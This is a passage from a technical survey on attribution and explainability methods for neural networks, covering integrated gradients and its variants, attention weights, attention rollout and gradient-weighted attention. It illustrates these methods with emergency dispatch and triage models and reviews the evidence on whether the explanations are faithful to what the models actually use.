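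The problem in the firing squad example also occurs inside the attention layer, where Edin and colleagues call it attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the language model and the dataset.

The missing gradients cause errors in practice. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used gradients to predict how the output of Pythia-12B, a language model, would change if they replaced one internal number with its counterpart from another prompt. When they made the replacements, they found that the gradients had missed many important queries and keys, often ones whose replacement changed the attention weights a great deal. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using gradients only for the steps after it, removed many of these misses and took less compute than two extra forward passes. They were looking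 for important parts of the network rather than important words, but the gradients of words pass through the same softmax.

### Why integrated gradients is only a partial cure

In the capped example, the gradients on the flat part of the path are exactly 0, so they add nothing to the attributions. In a real network, the output can stay flat while individual gradients are large. Over a stretch of the path where the logit does not change, one word might receive an attribution of +2 and another −2. These cancel in the sum, so completeness holds, but both appear in the explanation. They may reflect real opposing evidence that the model uses, or they may be artifacts of the network's shape.

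Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much these gradients contribute in three convolutional image classifiers. For each of 2,500 photographs, they followed the logit along the path from a blank baseline to the full image and marked the point where it had completed 90% of its rise. On average, that point came 28% of the way along the path for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. They then computed attributions separately for the unsaturated part of the path, before that point, and the saturated part, after it. The two sets add up to ordinary integrated gradients.

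By completeness, the attributions from the saturated part must add up to only 10% of the rise, but their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) was 1.7 to 2.5 times that of the attributions from the unsaturated part. When Miglani and colleagues instead started the saturated part at 99% of the rise, its attributions were still larger in two of the three networks.

They also compared the patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

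| Network | Unsaturated and saturated parts | Unsaturated part and full result | Saturated part and full result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The attribution from the full path most closely resembles the attribution from the part where the logit barely changed. Saturated gradients therefore dominate the total, although integration was meant to capture the region where the output changes.

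Saturated gradients seem to describe the model badly. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of attribution and measured how well each ranking separated important pixels from unimportant ones. On Inception-v3, the unsaturated part scored 0.28, the saturated part 0.16 and the full method 0.25, so dropping the saturated part helped a little.

Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the model's output along the path before trusting the result. For a dispatch model, the plot would show whether the output is flat along most of the path.

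Cutting off the flat part also has a drawback, because the explanation then rests entirely on the inputs least like the real case. If the logit completes most of its rise in the first 28% of the path, those inputs are all at least 72% blank. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show the danger of relying on such inputs. They moved a bump around in functions of two inputs, keeping it far from the case being explained, and the integrated gradients attributions changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the path. They also found that on their ResNet-50, with its own set of trained weights, integrated gradients collected most of its attribution early in the path, so the balance that Miglani and colleagues measured may not hold for every network.

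### Guided IG, Integrated Decision Gradients and IG²

Guided IG is the variant from the previous section that moves the features with the smallest gradients first. Among the features that have not yet reached their actual values, it moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients at each step.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Guided IG on loops, paths that start at an image, pass through random points and return. Because a loop ends at the image it started from, they argue that every pixel should receive an attribution of 0. Over 10,000 loops on three image classifiers, the mean squared error of Guided IG was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower than that of integrated gradients. They also compared the maps with regions that people had marked as relevant, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. On ordinary photographs, agreement rose from 0.63–0.67 to about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.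 On retina scans, it fell from 0.83 to 0.62 but rose to 0.86 when they forced the path back to the straight line at 20 points, so the method needs tuning for each kind of data.

Integrated Decision Gradients keeps the straight-line path but multiplies each gradient by how fast the output is rising at that point, so gradients from stretches where the output is flat contribute almost nothing. It first samples the output at evenly spaced points, then computes most of its gradients where the output rises. In one illustrated case, 50 points placed this way gave a map as good as 600 evenly spaced ones.

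Walker and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 photographs with three convolutional networks and four measures based on adding or removing pixels. It beat integrated gradients, the unsaturated part of integrated gradients alone, and Guided IG in all twelve comparisons. On ResNet101, for example, its score for deleting the top-ranked pixels (lower is better) was 0.108, compared with 0.181 for integrated gradients, 0.148 for the unsaturated part and 0.155 for Guided IG. Ordinary integrated gradients still performed worse when given the same well-placed points, so the weighting itself contributes to the improvement.

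However, the weighting breaks completeness, although Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps it. For example, f = min(1, x1 + x2) rises at a rate of 2 over the first half of the path, where each phrase has a gradient of 1. Each attribution is therefore 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1, and they add up to 2 although f changed by 1. An analyst can still compare the attributions with one another but cannot read them as parts of the logit.

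*IG-Lens* (2026) calls the underlying fault "sensitivity without response" and credits each step along the path with the change in output that actually occurred there, so the credits always sum to the total change. But the method divides a transformer's output among its layers, so an operator cannot use it to see which word mattered.

A slightly uneven version of the capped example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose "unresponsive" has a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, so that f = min(1, x1 + 0.9·x2), and a call contains both phrases.

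| Method | "Not breathing" | "Unresponsive" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting each phrase alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Guided IG moves "unresponsive" first because its gradient is smaller, and most of the increase in f has already occurred by the time "not breathing" moves. The weaker phrase therefore receives nine times the attribution of the stronger one. This would be a poor explanation to show a dispatcher, even though it satisfies completeness. The path also still crosses the plateau, with f flat for the last 45% of it, compared with 47% of the straight line.

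The third method, *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024), changes both the path and the baseline. It starts from the case to be explained and picks a reference case from another class. It then changes the input step by step so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of the reference. Each step follows the steepest direction, which usually takes the output off the plateau quickly. The end point of this search becomes the baseline, and the route becomes the path for integrating gradients. For a triage model, the reference could be a patient the model rated non-urgent, and the attributions would show which differences most affect the model's rating.

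Zhuo and Ge illustrate the benefit with the function max(x1, x2 − 1) at the point (3,3). On the straight line from a baseline of (0,0), x1 is always larger than x2 − 1, so integrated gradients gives x2 no attribution. IG² reaches a different baseline, (0,1), and gives x2 some attribution. Whether x2 should get any is debatable. Setting x2 to 0 would leave the output at 3, but if x1 were 0, the output would still be 2 because of x2.

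On ImageNet photographs, IG² scored 0.66 in a test that adds the top-ranked pixels first, compared with 0.48 for integrated gradients and 0.55 for Guided IG. On short questions that a convolutional network sorted by type, IG² barely outscored integrated gradients, 0.942 to 0.937. The result also depends on the class of the reference, so a service would have to choose a class and report it. The search does not keep yes/no fields at 0 or 1, so the baseline may be a record that no call could produce.

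### Tests on transformers and tabular data

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks and photographs. Newer work has tested some of the remedies on transformers, with smaller gains. Murphy and Shrestha tested a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 1,000 photographs by adding and removing the pixels that each method marked as supporting the class. The plain gradient scored 0.02, integrated gradients 0.21, Guided IG 0.24 and Integrated Decision Gradients 0.26. When they ranked pixels by the absolute value of the attribution, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored higher than all four. When they removed random sets of pixels, the summed attributions hardly predicted the change in the logit. Integrated gradients and both its variants scored between 0.02 and 0.03 on this test, where 1 would be perfect.

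Cai and colleagues tested attribution methods on SwinT, another vision transformer, by keeping only the pixels that a method ranked highest, retraining the network's final layer on the reduced images and measuring its accuracy. The pixels chosen by integrated gradients were hardly better than random ones, although the method had done well on ResNet-50.

Cai and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The first is a long plateau. If nearly all points on the path lie in a saturated region, averaging their gradients is no better than using a single gradient. Gradient times input performed about as badly, which supports this explanation. The second is cancellation between features. For f = (x1 − x2)² at (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0), the two inputs are equal all along the straight path, so every gradient and both attributions are 0. Yet setting either input to 0 would raise f from 0 to 1. Adding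 noise to the points on the path restored the method's performance. This fits the cancellation account, because noisy points leave the line x1 = x2, but it does not rule out the plateau.

For language models, the benefit of integration varies from model to model, so a result from one may not hold for another. Edin and colleagues compared methods on six text classification datasets by deleting the words each method ranked highest and measuring the effect on the prediction. On Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, integrated gradients scored higher than gradient times input on all six datasets, including 0.51 against 0.09 on BoolQ, a set of questions. On Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, it scored lower on all six, including 0.00 against 0.27 on BoolQ.

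*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) suggests that such failures occur because the path starts from embeddings of all zeros, an empty sentence unlike anything in the training data. Near that baseline, the attributions mostly reflect attention sinks, positions that attract large attention weights whatever they contain.

Edin and colleagues' remedy changes the backward pass instead of the path. It flattens the softmax while computing gradients, so that several attention scores count as changing together. It also holds the network's normalisation factors fixed and halves the gradient where two factors of a product depend on the same input. The combined method scored 0.68 for Qwen on BoolQ and beat integrated gradients in nearly all of their comparisons. But the softmax correction contributed little, since leaving it out usually changed the deletion scores by only a few hundredths. Leaving out the halving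 cut Gemma's BoolQ score from 0.59 to 0.09. Saturated attention is common in these models, but other faults in the gradients seem to harm word attributions more.

There is less evidence on tabular data, the usual form of wildfire and crime records. Zhuo and Ge used a synthetic benchmark with a small network, where they could approximate the true effect of each feature. IG² attributions correlated with those effects at 0.61, compared with 0.35 for integrated gradients and 0.34 for Guided IG. Expected gradients, which keeps the straight path but averages over real cases as baselines, reached 0.60, so a realistic baseline could account for nearly all of the improvement on this benchmark.

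Murphy and Shrestha trained small networks to predict bicycle rentals, house prices and wine quality. They tested whether the prediction rose when they restored the features with the highest attributions first, and fell when they restored those with the lowest first. Integrated gradients did far better than the plain gradient on all three datasets, scoring 0.82 against 0.10 on bicycle rentals. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by replacing features and uses no gradients, did better still, scoring 1.01. Murphy and Shrestha did not test Guided IG or Integrated Decision Gradients on these datasets.

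None of these experiments involved a model that scores emergencies, fires, crimes or patients. For a tabular risk model, the results suggest that using a realistic baseline and comparing with KernelSHAP is better than using a more elaborate integration path. For a transformer that processes call transcripts, the results give no reason to assume that integrated gradients will outperform gradient times input until someone has tested both on that model.

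### When a zero gradient is correct

A zero gradient correctly measures local sensitivity. In the call with both phrases, a slight change in either one would leave f at 1. The error is to conclude from the zero gradient that the phrases did not matter.

Edin and colleagues similarly write of their own remedy that whether an explanation should change one attention score or several depends on "the causal question being asked". A dispatcher who suspects that she misheard "unresponsive" wants to know whether the alert depends on that phrase alone. It does not, and an attribution of 0.5 could wrongly suggest that half the alert would disappear without it. A supervisor who asks why the call triggered an alert needs to know that both phrases supported it, so the zeros would mislead him.

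A zero gradient shows that a model's output is insensitive only to changes that stay within the range where the output is flat. Suppose the output stops rising at a temperature of 39.0°C and the patient's reading is 39.1°C. The gradient is 0, but if the thermometer reads half a degree too high, correcting the error could change the output. To find out whether a plausible correction would matter, the developer has to make it and run the model again.

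### Whether attention weights escape saturation

Attention weights come from the forward pass, so saturation cannot shrink them. A weight of 0.99 stays 0.99 however flat the softmax is around it. In the example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, both redundant positions keep their weights of 0.5, even though the gradients with respect to their attention scores are 0.

Attention weights do not measure how each word affects the output. They are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the risk score. They also ignore the size of the values they multiply. For example, a position with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the weighted average, while a position with a weight of only 0.1 but a value of 5 adds 0.5. Later layers may then amplify, reverse or discard the result. A gradient would reflect these changes, but the attention weights are computed before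 those layers run.

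## Attention weights and what they measure

An attention weight is only one item's weight in an average, so what an operator can learn from it depends on what the layer averages and how the rest of the network uses the result.

### One attention layer, step by step

Current language models use a form of attention that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The layer multiplies the list of numbers at each position by three learned matrices to get the query, key and value introduced in the previous section. For a position with query q, it uses the keys k_j and values v_j of all positions j to compute the scores s_j, the weights a_j and the output o:

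s_j = (q · k_j) / √d

a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

o = Σ_j a_j × v_j

Here q · k_j multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the products, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps long keys from producing scores so large that the softmax saturates. Queries and keys determine the weights, which then multiply the values. Because values come from a separate matrix, a position can have a large weight and a value that hardly matters.

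Suppose a call has two words, "please" and "unresponsive", the keys have length 4, and the products q · k_j are 4.4 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 2.2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose also that the rest of the network is linear, so that each value can be reduced to one number, the amount it adds to the logit per unit of weight. If that number is 0.1 for "please" and 5 for "unresponsive", the contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, as in the previous section's example. "Unresponsive" supplies about 85% of the total of 0.59 with a tenth of the attention, so a screen that shaded words by attention would highlight "please" instead.

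If the word "talking" replaced "unresponsive", with the same key but a value of −5, the weights would still be 0.9 and 0.1, but the logit would be −0.41. A dispatcher would see the same shading in both calls, even though "unresponsive" points to cardiac arrest and "talking" points away from it.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted value, a_j × v_j, instead of the weight alone. This corrects for the size of the value and would give 0.09 and 0.5 in the example. But a length is never negative, so "talking" would also get 0.5.

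Even signed contributions can mislead, because the weights must add up to 1. Deleting "please" from the original call gives "unresponsive" all the weight and raises the logit from 0.59 to 5. "Please" contributed +0.09, but its presence lowered the logit by 4.41 because it took weight from "unresponsive".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked whether highly weighted inputs support a trained model's prediction. They removed or masked the input with the largest explanation weight and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. Attention weights are never negative, so confidence should have fallen if they measured support, but it often rose. Across six tasks, from judging sentiment to answering questions about images, unsigned methods such as raw attention failed this test most often. Multiplying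 attention by its gradient reduced the failures considerably.

### From one layer to many

Before transformers, text classifiers often had a recurrent network with a single attention layer on top. *Deep Attention Model for Triage of Emergency Department Patients* (Gligorijevic, Stojanovic and colleagues, 2018) describes one example. Its recurrent network reads the nurse's notes in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word. A small network then gives each list a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the lists goes to the final layers. Each word gets one weight, so staff could in principle see all the weights as shading on the note.

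The original transformer encoder, described by Vaswani and colleagues, has six layers with eight heads each. A head is a separate attention calculation with its own queries, keys and values, and all the heads in a layer run in parallel. Each head produces a weight for every pair of positions, so a call transcript of 100 tokens yields 6 × 8 × 100 × 100 = 480,000 weights. Many classifiers add a special token to the text and compute the prediction from that token's final list of numbers. Developers therefore often display the last layer's weights from that token to the words, averaged over the heads. But Vaswani and colleagues observed that different heads learn different tasks, and an average can hide a head that matters.

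The average is also not specific to any one class. The forward pass computes one set of weights per patient, so a nurse who asks why the model chose the second of five urgency levels gets the same weights as one who asks why it did not choose the first.

Another difficulty is that each position comes to hold information from other words. In the phrase "no chest pain", the list of numbers at the position of "pain" also contains information from "no" and "chest", so a large weight on that position may have little to do with the word "pain". In the older design, the recurrent network carries information between words before the attention layer runs. In a transformer, this mixing happens again at every layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that input tokens mix heavily, although most positions can still be matched to the word they started from.

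Input tokens remain identifiable partly because of residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. A position therefore keeps its own information even if its attention weight on itself is 0. Attention weights alone don't show this contribution.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to account for both mixing and residual connections. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from a simplified layer that passes values on unchanged. If V holds the lists at all positions and W holds the attention weights, averaged over heads, the layer's output is V + W·V, or (W + I)·V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving this matrix makes each row add up to 1 again:

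A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer L down to the first gives the rollout:

rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

Each entry sums the weights of all the paths by which information could travel from an input token to a final position. A path's weight is the product of the weights of its steps.

For example, a two-layer model might read "not breathing" and make its prediction from the position of "breathing". In the first layer, that position gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself. In the second, it gives all its weight to itself. The last layer's attention therefore assigns 100% to "breathing", a word that would be reassuring by itself. Rollout makes the negation visible again, because it assigns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to "not" and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 to "breathing".

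Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the last layer's raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with this ranking, compared with 0.71 for rollout. The correlation for raw attention was 0.69 in the first layer but fell to −0.11 by the third.

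The improvement nearly disappeared on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model used to classify the sentiment of sentences. In its last layer, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Gradients have faults too, so these low correlations do not establish which explanation was wrong, but they do show that success on the small model does not guarantee success on others.

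Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow from a final position back to each word. It matched rollout on the verb task, at 0.70, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout. Doubling the length of a transcript would therefore multiply the computation by 16 instead of 4.

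Rollout needs an adjustment for models that process text from left to right, as most current language models do. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so early tokens have more paths to the output. In an emergency call, those tokens might be the dispatcher's greeting. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for the number of positions each token can reach.

Rollout still fixes the residual share at one half, whatever the real proportion is, leaves out the feed-forward layers that process each position between attention layers, and ignores the size and sign of the values. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to a transformer for regression, therefore interprets the result only as propagation through attention, not as the exact path of the model's internal states. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual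 Inspection* (2026) favours rollout because it closely reflects how a vision transformer routes information, but notes that the map is the same whichever class has the highest logit.

### Adding gradients to attention

The missing size, sign and class can all come from the gradient of the logit z with respect to each attention weight. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies the two:

attribution_j = a_j × ∂z/∂a_j

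In the two-word call, the gradients are 0.1 for "please" and 5 for "unresponsive", so the products of attention weight and gradient are 0.09 and 0.5. For "talking", the product is −0.5. These products are the exact contributions in this example because everything after the attention layer is linear. In a real network they are approximations. Explaining another class requires differentiating that class's logit instead.

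This method avoids one of the failures described in the previous section. When two redundant positions each had a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, the gradient with respect to their attention scores was 0. The gradient with respect to their weights, which leaves out that layer's softmax, is 1, so each position gets an attribution of 0.5. But if the logit is on a plateau, the gradients and attributions are still 0.

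Multiplying by the gradient in one layer does nothing about mixing in the layers before it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, therefore combine gradients with a product over layers like the one in rollout. They first use a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, starting from the chosen class, to give each attention weight a relevance R. For each layer they then compute

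Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ∇A holds the gradients with respect to the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign replaces negative products with 0. Multiplying the matrices Ā across the layers gives the explanation. The gradients also settle how much each head counts, which a plain average does not.

Residual connections can make relevance propagation numerically unstable. Suppose a connection adds 100 and −99 to get 1, and the result has a relevance of 1. Dividing the relevance in proportion gives 100 to one branch and −99 to the other. The total is right, but such numbers can grow out of control over many layers. Chefer and colleagues rescale the branches so that each one's share of the relevance is proportional to its absolute size, which here gives about 0.503 and 0.497. The total is still 1, and neither branch can receive more than the whole.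 However, the branch that lowered the sum now has positive relevance.

They tested the method on ViT-base, a vision transformer, by masking more and more pixels in the ImageNet validation photographs and averaging the model's accuracy across the masking levels. Accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first, and hold up when the least relevant are masked first.

| Explanation | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) |
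|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues, predicted class | 17.0 | 54.2 |
| Chefer and colleagues, correct class | 16.0 | 55.0 |

Rollout alone achieved most of the improvement over raw attention in the second test. When Chefer and colleagues replaced the gradients in their formula with plain attention weights, both results worsened by a little over one point. Their method had a clearer advantage on photographs of two objects, where it produced a separate map for each class and rollout could produce only one.

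A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) simplified the method in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. They dropped the relevance propagation and used the attention weights themselves. Each layer contributes Ā, the positive part of ∇A ⊙ A averaged over heads. The method starts with R = I and updates R to R + Ā·R at each layer. The new version is easier to program and also works for models that combine text with images.

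Both versions need a backward pass and discard negative products. In the call with "talking", the word that lowered the logit by 0.5 would receive 0. A dispatcher who wanted to know what counted against an arrest would need a second explanation. For a model with one sigmoid output, the developer can produce it by differentiating −z instead of z.

People tend to find gradient-weighted attention more sensible than attention alone, though the agreement is modest. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, two families of text transformers, to detect biased sentences in news. They compared the weight on each word with the words experts had marked as biased. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, last-layer attention and rollout scored between 0.43 and 0.58, and last-layer gradient-weighted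 attention between 0.54 and 0.69. This comparison measures plausibility, because the experts marked the words they thought were biased, not the words the models used.

### When the explained model is a different model

Methods that combine gradients and attention can fail in less visible ways. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao and Wang, 2025) explains the outputs of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. Zhao and Wang note that CLIP's attention maps are extremely sparse, with nearly all the weight on a few positions. Their method multiplies each position's value by a gradient and replaces the softmax weight with a smoother measure of similarity between query and key.

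Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, first show that the gradient part is not new. A layer's output is o = Σ_j a_j × v_j, so by the chain rule

∂z/∂a_j = (∂z/∂o) · v_j

The right side is what Grad-ECLIP computes from the values, and the left side is the attention gradient that Chefer and colleagues already used.

Their more serious objection is that Grad-ECLIP merges the attention heads in each layer it explains into one without retraining the model, so the explanation describes an altered model. On 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet-V2 test set, merging the heads in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder cut the share of correct classifications from 55.90% to 2.22%. In one illustration, the altered model scored a mismatched image and caption at 22.5 and two correct pairs at about 17.5, yet the heat maps for the correct pairs still looked convincing.

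The smoother similarity measure can also change which position gets more weight. Cui and Fan give the example of a query (1, 0) and two keys, (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414). The dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so a softmax gives the second position more weight. Grad-ECLIP first scales every vector to length 1, which makes the dot products 0.8 and 0.71, so the first position gets more weight.

Cui and Fan conclude from this that an explanation should be faithful to the original model and align with the model's performance. The first principle is hard to dispute, but the second is less secure, because a model can attend to the right object and still score the match badly, and a heat map shows only how the score divides among regions. Their own deletion test also gives Grad-ECLIP some support. Removing the 10% of pixels it ranked highest cut accuracy from 0.71 to 0.52. The altered model could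 hardly have reached 0.71, so the maps must have picked out some pixels that the intact model needed, although the test included no random ranking for comparison.

Cui and Fan develop methods that compete with Grad-ECLIP, and they wrote the critique after reviewers repeatedly asked them to compare their work with it, but the fall to 2.22% does not depend on their motives. A hospital that simplified a triage model to make its attention easier to display would need to check that the model's scores had not changed.

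### Combining numbers and categories

Research on tabular records suggests another way to combine the two kinds of explanation. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) use a transformer that treats each field of a patient's record as a token. They find simple rules in the model's internal numbers, such as "number 5 is above 0.44", and then look for the measurements behind each rule.

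For numeric fields, they multiply the absolute gradient of the internal number by the absolute value of the field. They consider this product undefined for categorical fields, so they also take the attention weight from the classification token to every field, averaged over three layers and over the patients who satisfy the rule. They rescale each set of scores to sum to 1 and average the two sets. The five highest-scoring fields then go into a small decision tree, which produces a readable rule such as "plasma glucose above 127.5 and body mass index above 29.8".

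The ranking mixes quantities with different meanings. Gradient scores measure sensitivity and attention scores measure shares of an average, so rescaling does not make them comparable. The pipeline also shifts numeric fields so that the training average becomes 0. A blood pressure reading equal to that average therefore gets a gradient score of 0, however much the model relies on blood pressure, but keeps a positive attention weight. Categories can also be scored with gradients instead of attention, because the model represents each category by an embedding and the gradient can be multiplied by that embedding, as is usual for words.

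The readable rules beat rules learned directly from the measurements on five of six datasets. In a large US diabetes survey, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.76 for the readable rules and 0.53 for the directly learned ones. On a heart disease dataset, translating the internal rules into readable ones lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.72. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues did not test gradients or attention alone, or check whether changing the top-ranked fields changed the model's internal numbers. The accuracy of the rules therefore shows that the selected fields predict the disease, but not that the transformer used them.

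### Attention as a reason for triage staff

Gligorijevic and colleagues trained their emergency department model on records from a hospital that had 338,500 visits in three years. The model predicts how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, a patient will need. They argue that staff will not accept an estimate without an explanation, and that high attention weights can show them which words the model took into account.

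Their evidence is a handful of example complaints. The model gave high weights to words such as "gunshot", "chest pain" and "syncopal" (fainting), and lower weights to "pt" (patient). They concede the quality of the weights is "difficult to properly quantify", and suggest letting staff grade them so that the model can learn better ones. Such grades would measure plausibility, and training on them could make the weights more convincing without making them more faithful.

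Other results in the same paper give reasons for caution. The researchers also trained a version without attention weights, which simply adds up the lists of numbers for all the words. Using text alone, it identified patients who needed three or more resources with 78.8% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for the attention model. Attention helped more in predicting the exact number of resources, raising accuracy from 39.6% to 43.3%. The version without attention can mark a word as important only through the numbers in its list. The attention model can also do this, and its weights will not show it. Vital signs enter the network after the attention layer and have no weights, so a nurse could not learn from the shading that a racing pulse had raised the estimate.

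IBM researchers went further and tested their model's attention weights. In *Patient Risk Assessment and Warning Symptom Detection Using Deep Attention-Based Neural Networks*, Girardi, Ji and colleagues (2018) trained a model on 600,000 German-language notes written by doctors, as part of a commercial triage system. The model assigns patients to urgent care, general practice or telecare (advice by phone). One version uses the full notes, and another uses only a list of symptoms and diseases extracted from them.

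The network is convolutional and examines windows of one to five items, with a separate attention layer for each window size. A window of one item contains nothing from its neighbours, so its weight applies to that symptom alone. Windows of two can reveal combinations. For example, loss of consciousness had a warning score of 0.32 and head injury 0.55, but the pair scored 1.0. The weights for single symptoms describe only one part of the network, however, because the other window sizes also feed the prediction.

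To calculate a symptom's warning score, Girardi and colleagues divided its attention weight by the largest weight in the same record and averaged the result over all urgent cases that contained the symptom. Shortness of breath scored 1.0 and a wart on the foot 0.01. They then removed the highest-scoring symptoms from each record and measured recall, the share of cases in a class that the model still identified.

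| Symptoms removed | Urgent care recall | Telecare recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 72.0% |
| One at random | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| One with the highest score | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Two at random | 62.8% | 73.3% |
| Two with the highest scores | 53.6% | 77.0% |

For urgent cases, removing the top-scoring symptom reduced performance by 4.4 points more than removing one at random, and removing the top two reduced it by 9.2 points more. The scores therefore carry information about what the model needs to recognise an emergency. The effect was much smaller on the full notes, which Girardi and colleagues attribute to the larger number of words in each case.

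For telecare, recall rose when the highest-scoring symptoms were removed. It should have fallen if those symptoms had led the model to recommend a phone call. Perhaps the model recommends telecare when there are no alarming symptoms, and attention weights on the symptoms a patient has cannot show that the absence of others mattered.

The test also uses averages over thousands of patients, so it supports using the scores to compile a list of warning symptoms, which was one of the system's purposes. Girardi and colleagues also present the weights in a single record as the reason for that patient's recommendation, but they did not test those weights separately. A symptom can have a high average score and still play little part in one patient's result, for instance when three other symptoms in the record would each have been enough for a recommendation of urgent care.

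## The dispute over attention as explanation

Girardi and colleagues were not unusual in presenting attention weights as the reason for a single prediction. The practice was common in language research when Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against it. Their argument has four steps:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word mattered.
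2. If they explain it, very different weights should produce a different prediction. Otherwise the other weights would be an equally good explanation.
3. The attention weights of common text classifiers often meet neither requirement.
4. Such weights therefore do not explain the predictions.

Later papers disputed both requirements and some of the experiments.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace trained models on ten datasets, for tasks that included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles. Their main model was a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top, much like the triage model of Gligorijevic and colleagues.

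In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with the size of its gradient and with the change in the model's output when the word was deleted. They measured how well the resulting word rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion, depending on the dataset and class.

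Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. In this network, the average agreement between attention and gradients was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect the lower agreement in the original model comes from its recurrent network, which mixes information between words.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when they computed the gradients. A word can affect the output through the information at its own position and by changing how much weight each position gets, but their gradients capture only the first effect. They defend this choice by saying they wanted to know how the output responds to a word when attention stays as shown in the heat map. But this choice leaves out effects like the one in the previous section's call, where deleting "please" shifted its weight to "unresponsive".

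The choice also makes agreement easier for the simpler network. If each position holds only its own word and the weights are constant, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by how strongly the output responds to that word, so the same attention weight enters both rankings. Deletion avoids this problem because the model recomputes the attention weights for the shortened text. Measured by deletion, agreement was still about 0.375 higher on average for the simpler network than for the recurrent one, which supports the suspicion about mixing.

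The requirement of agreement is open to question. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports an objection by Neely and colleagues that testing an explanation by its agreement with another measure assumes that the other measure is nearly right. Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and deletion do not provide ground truth about a model, that many irrelevant words may add noise to τ, and that attention might agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

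Noise cannot fully explain the low correlations with attention. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, and noise should have lowered their agreement too. They may agree partly because both measure the effect of changing a word. The low correlations therefore show that attention measures something else. This matters to a dispatcher, who would naturally read a highlighted word as one that changed the score.

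### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested whether very different attention weights would change a trained network's prediction by altering only those weights. They first shuffled the weights in each text 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. For example, the model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

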